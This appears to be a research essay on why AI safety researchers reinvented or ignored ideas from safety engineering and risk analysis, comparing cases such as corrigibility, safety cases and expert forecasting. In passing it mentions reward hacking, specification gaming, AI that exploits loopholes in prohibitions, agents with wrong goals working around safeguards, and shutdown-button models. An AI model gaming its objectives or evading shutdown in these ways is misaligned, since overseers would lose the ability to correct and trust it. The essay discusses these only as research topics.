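| Situation | Chance of finding an answer | Expected saving | Cost of the search | Worth searching? |
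|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the terms | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% | 18 days | 2 days | Yes |
| Has to guess the terms | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 4 days | 2 days | Yes |
| Has to guess the terms and learn to read the field | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 4 days | 5 days | No |

Suppose the researcher in the middle row finds nothing and considers trying other search terms. Each failure makes it less likely that an answer exists. If each new round again has a 20% chance of finding an existing answer, the expected saving from another round drops to 3.6 days after one failure and just under two days after five, so the researcher should then stop. Five rounds would still miss an existing answer about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so even someone who searches sensibly will sometimes reinvent things.

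The rule changes if the older work also contains a warning. If the same search has a 10% chance of preventing a mistake that would waste another 200 days, the expected saving is 0.1 × (40 + 200) = 24 days, and the search is worthwhile even in the bottom row. A mistake with dangerous technology can do far more harm than wasting time, so researchers should search more than they would just to save time.

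AI is also making searches easier. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Le, Luong and 21 others (2026) examined 700 questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. They settled 13. For eight of these, they found a solution already in the literature, and they concluded that the problems had been open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

An old proof can easily be mistaken for a new one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, counts 57 Erdős problems on which AI worked largely alone and nobody had identified comparable earlier work. For another 24, someone found such work afterwards. Those 24 make up 30% of the 81 problems, although the list is selective and includes partial and incorrect results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one problem AI solved had appeared in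 China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Ideas about risk are harder to compare than theorems. A mathematician can check whether two statements are equivalent, but it took a close reading to see that Collingridge and Soares used "corrigibility" to mean different things. An AI search tool would probably have found Collingridge's book in seconds, but someone would still have had to decide whether it was relevant.

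### What independence is worth

A second, independent derivation is also evidence that the idea is right. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a competent researcher would arrive at it 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. After one researcher arrives at it, its probability of being true is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If another does so independently, the probability rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09) = 90%. If the second researcher copied the first, it stays at 75%.

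The duplication provides some confirmation that meeting a specification does not make a system safe. Leveson learned this from spacecraft and chemical plants, and AI researchers learned it from machines that learn, so it probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of either. The confirmation is only partial, since both may have drawn on Wiener, and it is worth less because few people doubted the claim. The think tank IFP similarly argues that the value of repeating a biomedical study depends partly on how likely the repetition is to overturn the result. *The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research* (2015) estimated that more than half of biomedical research done before human trials is irreproducible, costing about $28 billion a year in the United States. When errors are that common, repeating some studies is worth the money.

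Other scientists also keep using work that comes second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races to determine protein structures and found that the losing teams received 21% fewer citations. Scientists had expected a loss of 59%, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). It also reports that the most competitive races produced faster but significantly worse work, so fear of duplication can itself do harm.

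Reinventing an idea can make it more precise. The formal model of the shutdown button shows exactly how a plausible solution fails, which Collingridge's general advice could not, and the account of reward hacking is more specific than a warning about incomplete requirements. But the shutdown model leaves out how much people may have come to depend on the machine.

Newcomers may avoid errors that an established field passes on to its students. An AI researcher who studied safety in 2010 might, depending on the textbook, have learned that accidents begin with a broken part, an assumption Leveson was arguing against. In forecasting, borrowing from superforecasters, the best-known outside experts, would have made predictions less accurate, because they underestimated AI progress more than AI specialists did.

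### The missing comparison

Estimating what was lost to duplication requires judging what AI researchers would have done if they had known the older work. They might have used it immediately, or decided that it did not fit machines that learn. Measuring the loss as the number of years between the older publication and the later one assumes that they would have used the older work immediately and that it would have worked.

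It also matters how soon someone else would have made the connection. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examines 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely replaced an earlier work in later researchers' citations. Several papers often replaced the same work, as when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each reformulated Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof. The paper concludes that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. If so, a missed borrowing only delays an idea. However, two papers can replace the same work without making the same discovery, so the study's data don't show how long the delay would be.

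The patent study's method could provide better evidence. Its researchers could compare similar inventions because a change in the law gave some inventors earlier access to others' work. In AI research, a funder might set a date after which projects must include a search of older safety literature, or a company might assign a system safety engineer to only some teams. Researchers could then compare how long projects took and how many known mistakes they contained, both before and after the change and between affected and unaffected teams.

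An experiment would be more convincing. Forty research teams could be given the same problem, such as designing a procedure for stopping an AI agent, with a random half also getting a day with a specialist from the older field. Judges who did not know which teams had received help would score the designs. They should also look for good ideas that only the teams without help had, because otherwise the results would show the harm of working independently but not the benefits. Measuring lost credibility would need a separate study, in which researchers asked regulators whose advice they had set aside and why.

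## What kept the literatures apart

In 2026 a system safety engineer who also campaigns on existential risk from AI asked publicly why so few people in the profession work on AI safety. The engineer, who had designed safety cases and attended accident investigations, blamed both communities. Many safety engineers assume that their methods will work unchanged on advanced AI, or refuse to accept that AI poses a serious risk. Many AI researchers rightly doubt that the methods transfer so easily, but also ignore what engineers know about assurance and organisations. The AI organisations the engineer had talked to always had serious doubts about whether system safety applied to their work.

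That is one person's experience, but there is other evidence of barriers on both sides.

### Forums, funders and institutes

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied four activities of the AI safety community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which calls the study an ethnography, reports that it also found close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

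Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, joins an AI company, and reads research on the community's forums after work. None of these steps would introduce the student to a safety engineer. But the study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed, because the researchers deliberately left out parallel communities. Risk analysts also have their own society, journal and jargon.

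According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum have to earn its members' trust by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. In 2023 the computer scientist David Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write papers for those venues, and were too busy. One reply to *Publish or perish*, Krueger's appeal to use the venues, argued that preparing conference papers could halve some people's research output.

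Publishing on forums probably hid AI research from safety engineers, but AI researchers could still read safety engineering textbooks. Peer reviewers might have pointed out missing references, but only if they knew the older work. Soares and colleagues presented their corrigibility paper at a workshop of a major AI conference, but the paper did not cite Collingridge. Preprints are even less likely to have caused the separation, since they are free to read and most machine learning researchers use them.

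Of the 2,182 AI safety papers counted in *Whose Safety?* (2026), 97.1% appeared at machine learning and language-processing venues and the other 2.9% at three AI ethics venues. The sample seems to have included no safety engineering journals or conferences, so the count may not show how narrow the field's venues are.

Researchers can also reinvent the work of close neighbours. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that existing methods are being "rediscovered" by newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network works internally. Both groups are computer scientists and could easily read each other's preprints.

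Private money let researchers work on AI risk outside ordinary university departments. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Transformer also gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. A researcher in an engineering or geography department would have had colleagues who knew some of the older literature, while one at a small institute might not.

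However, most of the money arrived after the corrigibility paper and *Concrete Problems* were published. Open Philanthropy also funded Muehlhauser's studies of old forecasts, which are among the field's most careful attempts to learn from the past. Working at a university did not guarantee contact with the relevant researchers either. The Future of Humanity Institute, for example, was in Oxford's philosophy faculty.

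### What researchers learned to count as evidence

According to *Toward safety case inspired basic research*, speculative questions about superintelligence first attracted people from basic science and philosophy, and applied scientists became more influential later. Philosophers and mathematicians look for arguments and proofs, whereas machine learning researchers run tests. Of the safety papers sampled in *Whose Safety?*, 93.8% relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on evidence from deployed systems. An analyst using Leveson's methods has to know who watches an alarm and who may order a shutdown, which no automated test of a model can show.

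Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Technical researchers worked across disciplines significantly less often than those who studied governance or AI's place in society. Cost was one reason researchers avoided studies with human participants. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to give up a study of people that would have cost $300,000. A doctoral student described a supervisor interested only in benchmarks and in building more general AI. The student planned to work other interests into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

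The survey is indirect evidence, since its questions were about research on people, not safety engineering. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly through an interdisciplinary conference, so they may have underestimated how isolated technical researchers are.

Recruitment from computer science can explain only part of the separation, because Leveson, Bloomfield and Rushby are computer scientists too. They worked on software for aircraft and other critical systems, where a mistake can kill people. Machine learning students, by contrast, could finish a doctorate without hearing of hazard analysis.

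### Khlaaf's case against the new vocabulary

AI researchers who searched for their own term, "specification gaming," were unlikely to find engineers' work on incomplete requirements. The engineer who blamed both communities thought the same failures occurred in both fields and the difference was mostly in language.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has also worked on AI, is more concerned about words the two fields share. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argues that AI developers confuse safety with alignment. In system safety, a requirement states what the makers or users want a system to do, while safety means that the system doesn't harm people, property or the environment. On this view, alignment with human intentions is a kind of requirement. For example, an AI debt collector that called people as often as its owner wanted,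 and drove some of them to despair, would be aligned but not safe. Khlaaf thinks even a well-meant goal needs a separate search for hazards.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", that is, of keeping the engineers' words but changing what they mean.

| Term | Engineers' meaning | Use in AI that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise |
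|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harm to people, the environment and important assets | Making models follow human intentions, or stopping dangerous abilities from spreading |
| Safety case | An argument that a system meets a limit set beforehand | In Google DeepMind's framework, a basis for setting targets for safeguards |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack to test whether an organisation detects it and responds | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

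Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about military use. An official who reads that a model has a safety case may assume that it meets a defence standard. Engineering standards often set numerical limits. At the lowest of four common safety levels, a protective system may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest no more than 0.01%. A company's claim that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" gives no such figure and does not define a catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that the companies decide how much risk is tolerable. They cite Chauncey Starr's view that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide how much to accept.

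Some AI researchers accept part of the criticism. Joshua Achiam, who later led mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes this in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, also by an AI safety researcher, concedes that people who call a model aligned usually mean only that it seems aligned to them, which leads to false assurance.

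The usual reply is that a capable agent's goals are themselves a hazard, since an agent with the wrong goals could work around the other safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West call concerns about such autonomy speculative. But companies now let AI agents write and run code on internal systems, so an analyst has good reason to consider what an agent might try to do. Another reply, from the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), is that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude projects that count as AI safety on a broader definition.

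The accusation doesn't apply equally to everyone. Buhl and colleagues, for example, took their definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence rather than redefining the term. A changed meaning also doesn't prove a motive, and Khlaaf and Myers West allow that the weakening of safety principles may be inadvertent. Khlaaf and Myers West also overstate how settled the engineers' own methods are. They say that defeaters, the explicit doubts attached to a safety case, dealt with confirmation bias long ago, but Bloomfield and Rushby, who recommend defeaters, still consider that bias a major hazard.

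The changed meanings better explain what an idea loses after another field adopts it than why a field fails to adopt it. Feakins and colleagues describe an AI paper that interprets British military rules to mean that "testing can stop" once a developer has one convincing safety case. The people who wrote it knew about safety cases but had probably learned a poor version of them. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli thinks rapid, lasting progress is unlikely until people agree on what it means for the use of AI to be safe.

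### The belief that advanced AI is new

Byrnes is one of the few AI safety researchers to have explained in detail why engineers' methods don't fit AI. He worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, alongside people who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions. They used models to predict its behaviour and checked the predictions against many measurements.

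He then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as successful as Amazon. Nobody can write a specification for its decisions, because its value lies in thinking of things nobody has thought of yet. A long list of prohibitions wouldn't help either. If the AI obeys only the letter of the list, it will find loopholes, and if it obeys the spirit, one line telling it not to do bad things would be enough.

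But Byrnes still thinks that the engineers' standards are the minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and that nobody yet knows how to meet them for such an AI. On this view, AI companies are reckless to continue without meeting them.

One commenter objected that STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards, requires an analyst to specify the outcomes to avoid, not everything the system should do. Another thought that many copies of an AI could check one another, as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. A third suggested making AI very reliable at narrow tasks first. Byrnes answered that a car proven safe on a warm indoor track may still crash in cold rain, and that nobody can safely test AI in the conditions that matter most. This seriously limits testing, but an analyst can still use STPA to study how people would stop an AI without knowing what the AI will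 invent.

People who think a problem has no precedent have less reason to consult older work. Bostrom argued along these lines in 2002, when he called experience with ordinary disasters a poor guide to existential risk. The belief that a problem is new is therefore a plausible cause of the neglect of disaster research. In other fields, it may have come later, as a justification for not having read the older work. The belief doesn't always stop people from borrowing. The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI thinks that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for smarter-than-human AI, yet still used a risk matrix and the idea of hidden failures.

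### Barriers in the older disciplines

Cost may have discouraged casual reading, but it can't explain why AI researchers missed Leveson's work, because MIT Press offered a free electronic copy of her 2011 book. Some of the other most relevant works were also free. RAND put its Delphi reports online, and anyone could download MIL-STD-882. But most research in journals such as *Safety Science* and *Risk Analysis* has been behind paywalls, and organisations such as the International Electrotechnical Commission charge for their standards, so a researcher at a small institute without a university library would have had trouble browsing this literature. Collingridge's 1980 book was also harder to get, though articles about it were easy to find.

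Much of what safety engineers know isn't in any publication. Khlaaf (2023) blames "silos between communities" and practitioners' implicit knowledge for mistakes that AI researchers make when they adopt engineering methods. Readers may not learn from a published fault tree, for instance, when in a project to draw one or which dangers it will miss. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) argues that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, because safety analysis depends on judgement and experience. If so, an AI researcher learning the method needs to work with an engineer as well as read about it.

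Engineers and their employers can also have legal reasons not to discuss risks. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), researchers asked 37 people, many of whom they knew, for interviews, and eight agreed. Two of the eight asked to see the questions first to make sure they had approval to discuss the subject. The researchers suspected that people were reluctant because talking about known risks can create liability, though busy professionals turn down interviews for many reasons.

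A newcomer would also have found that the experts disagreed, for example over Leveson's criticisms of risk estimates and safety cases. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that fault trees and similar hardware methods don't suit AI. Two years later, Khlaaf and Myers West listed fault tree analysis among the established methods that red-teaming should not replace. The later paper is about whole military systems, so the two statements may be compatible, but they could easily confuse a beginner.

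Despite these disputes, Clymer and colleagues borrowed safety cases. They also took up Leveson's published objections to the method, which improved their use of it.

The older methods also have limits that their own experts acknowledge. *Risk of What* proposes extending safety analysis to psychological harm, but warns that harm to society as a whole would pose "intractable practical challenges" for current methods. An AI researcher who worried about a gradual loss of human control might have found few methods ready to use.

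Finally, for many years few established researchers took the subject seriously. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Both were describing academics in general or in AI, and most of the evidence about safety engineers comes from the safety engineer who blamed both communities. Some engineers studied AI much earlier, including Bloomfield and Rushby in 1988, but they worked on the AI of the time, not on machines that might exceed human ability.

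This scepticism may have caused some of the isolation on the AI side. Researchers whom universities dismissed had good reason to start their own forums and look for private funding. Some academics then took the forums as further proof that the researchers weren't serious. Krueger warned that unsupported claims on LessWrong led established researchers to think its users were confident but ignorant.

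### Early bridges

The literatures were never completely separate. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, both took part in meetings of the Society for Risk Analysis. Baum had a doctorate in geography and Barrett one in engineering and public policy. Both were trained in or near the older disciplines, and they used one of those disciplines' methods, the fault tree, to analyze how superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

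The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software developer Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Its researchers edited the 2018 special issue of *Futures* in which the disaster researchers' scheme reached existential risk studies. The centre relied partly on private donations, which is further evidence that philanthropy could also bring disciplines together.

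A few individuals connected the literatures themselves. Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI in 2018. That year he also co-wrote the paper that introduced the disaster researchers' scheme, and one of his co-authors, Kristian Lauta, specialised in disaster law. In 2022 Khlaaf, Achiam and three others published a hazard analysis of language models that write code, so OpenAI had worked with a safety engineer before safety cases became popular in AI.

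These contacts brought ideas into AI risk research, but few people used them. Anthropic's first framework, published six years after Barrett and Baum's fault trees, set no numerical limit on risk.

Meeting at the same venue did not always connect the fields. Firschein and colleagues presented their Delphi study at an AI conference in 1973, yet later surveys of AI researchers did not adopt the method. Bo and colleagues recruited interviewees at an interdisciplinary conference, and one interviewee said that attempts to connect disciplines there "didn't quite work this year".

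### Why safety cases crossed over and Collingridge's corrigibility did not

A safety case is a document that somebody has to write, so people who search for the term will find standards, examples and reports on what went wrong. Collingridge's corrigibility is a quality that decisions can have. No regulator requires a report on it, and most scholars who cited him did not mention it.

Safety cases also came at a better time. In 2024 companies had powerful models to release and had promised governments to manage severe risks, so they needed a way to justify their decisions. In 2014 the researchers at MIRI were working on a mathematical problem about machines that did not exist, and advice on choosing power stations would not have helped them.

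Several people who brought safety cases into AI research worked in Britain, where the method was best known. Krueger, who co-wrote the paper by Clymer and colleagues, was then at Cambridge and had worked with the government taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Buhl and several co-authors belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The AI Safety Institute then started a research programme on safety cases and invited Bloomfield and Rushby to speak.

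Support from a regulator helped ideas reach AI companies, but it was not enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive oversaw offshore safety cases and published numerical limits on tolerable risk, yet AI companies adopted only safety cases. Developers can at least begin a safety case with the test results they have, but to apply a limit on deaths per year they would need a probability that nobody can estimate well.

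### Nine explanations and six cases

| Case | Explanations that fit | Explanations that fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Recruitment, and no contact with scholars of technology policy | Vocabulary, because both fields used the same word |
| Expert forecasts | The effort of running several rounds with thousands of people | Paywalls, because RAND's reports were free |
| Accidents in which every part works | Recruitment and vocabulary | Forums and philanthropy, because the authors of *Concrete Problems* worked at companies and universities |
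| Safety cases | Contact with British experts, and demand from governments | Forums, funding and recruitment, which had changed little when the idea crossed |
| Limits on risk | The lack of usable probabilities | Ignorance, because some AI risk researchers knew the methods |
| The parts of a disaster risk | Recruitment, and the belief that past disasters are a poor guide | Work outside universities, because Bostrom and Ord were at Oxford |

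Differences in recruitment fit the three cases where ideas failed to cross between the literatures or crossed late, but they don't explain why similar recruits later adopted safety cases. Differences in vocabulary clearly fit only the accident case, and separate forums don't fully explain any of the six cases.

AI researchers took up an older idea when someone among them knew it well and they could use it immediately. This is the only explanation that fits all six examples. Safety cases and the disaster researchers' scheme from 2018 met both conditions, while Collingridge's corrigibility met neither. Some researchers knew about numerical limits and Delphi, but the limits required data that was missing, and Delphi's repeated rounds took a lot of work. Some of Leveson's lessons would have been useful in 2016, but apparently nobody on the *Concrete Problems* team knew them well enough to use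 them.

This explanation is easy to fit to the facts afterwards, because almost any idea that people ignored can be called unfamiliar or hard to use. There are also nine candidate causes, five on the AI side and four in the older disciplines, but only six cases. Suppose none of the nine had any real effect, and each had a 50% chance of seeming to fit any given case. A particular cause would then have a 7/64 chance, or about 11%, of seeming to fit at least five of the six cases. The chance that at least one of the nine would do so is 1 − (57/64)⁹, or about 65%. This calculation treats the causes as independent, which they are not, so it gives only a rough idea of the risk of a false match.

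The choice of cases is also a problem. These six attracted attention because people had noticed that the new ideas resembled older ones. They leave out ideas that AI researchers borrowed easily, such as the game theory that Soares and colleagues cited, and older ideas that AI researchers neither used nor reinvented. If researchers who borrowed easily had also written on forums and received private grants, those conditions would look much less like barriers.

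A fairer sample would start with the older disciplines. Researchers could draw 100 ideas at random from the indexes of those disciplines' textbooks and ask specialists which would have been useful for AI. For each useful idea, they could then check whether AI researchers borrowed it, reinvented it or never used it, and whether anyone on the AI team had worked with people from the older field.
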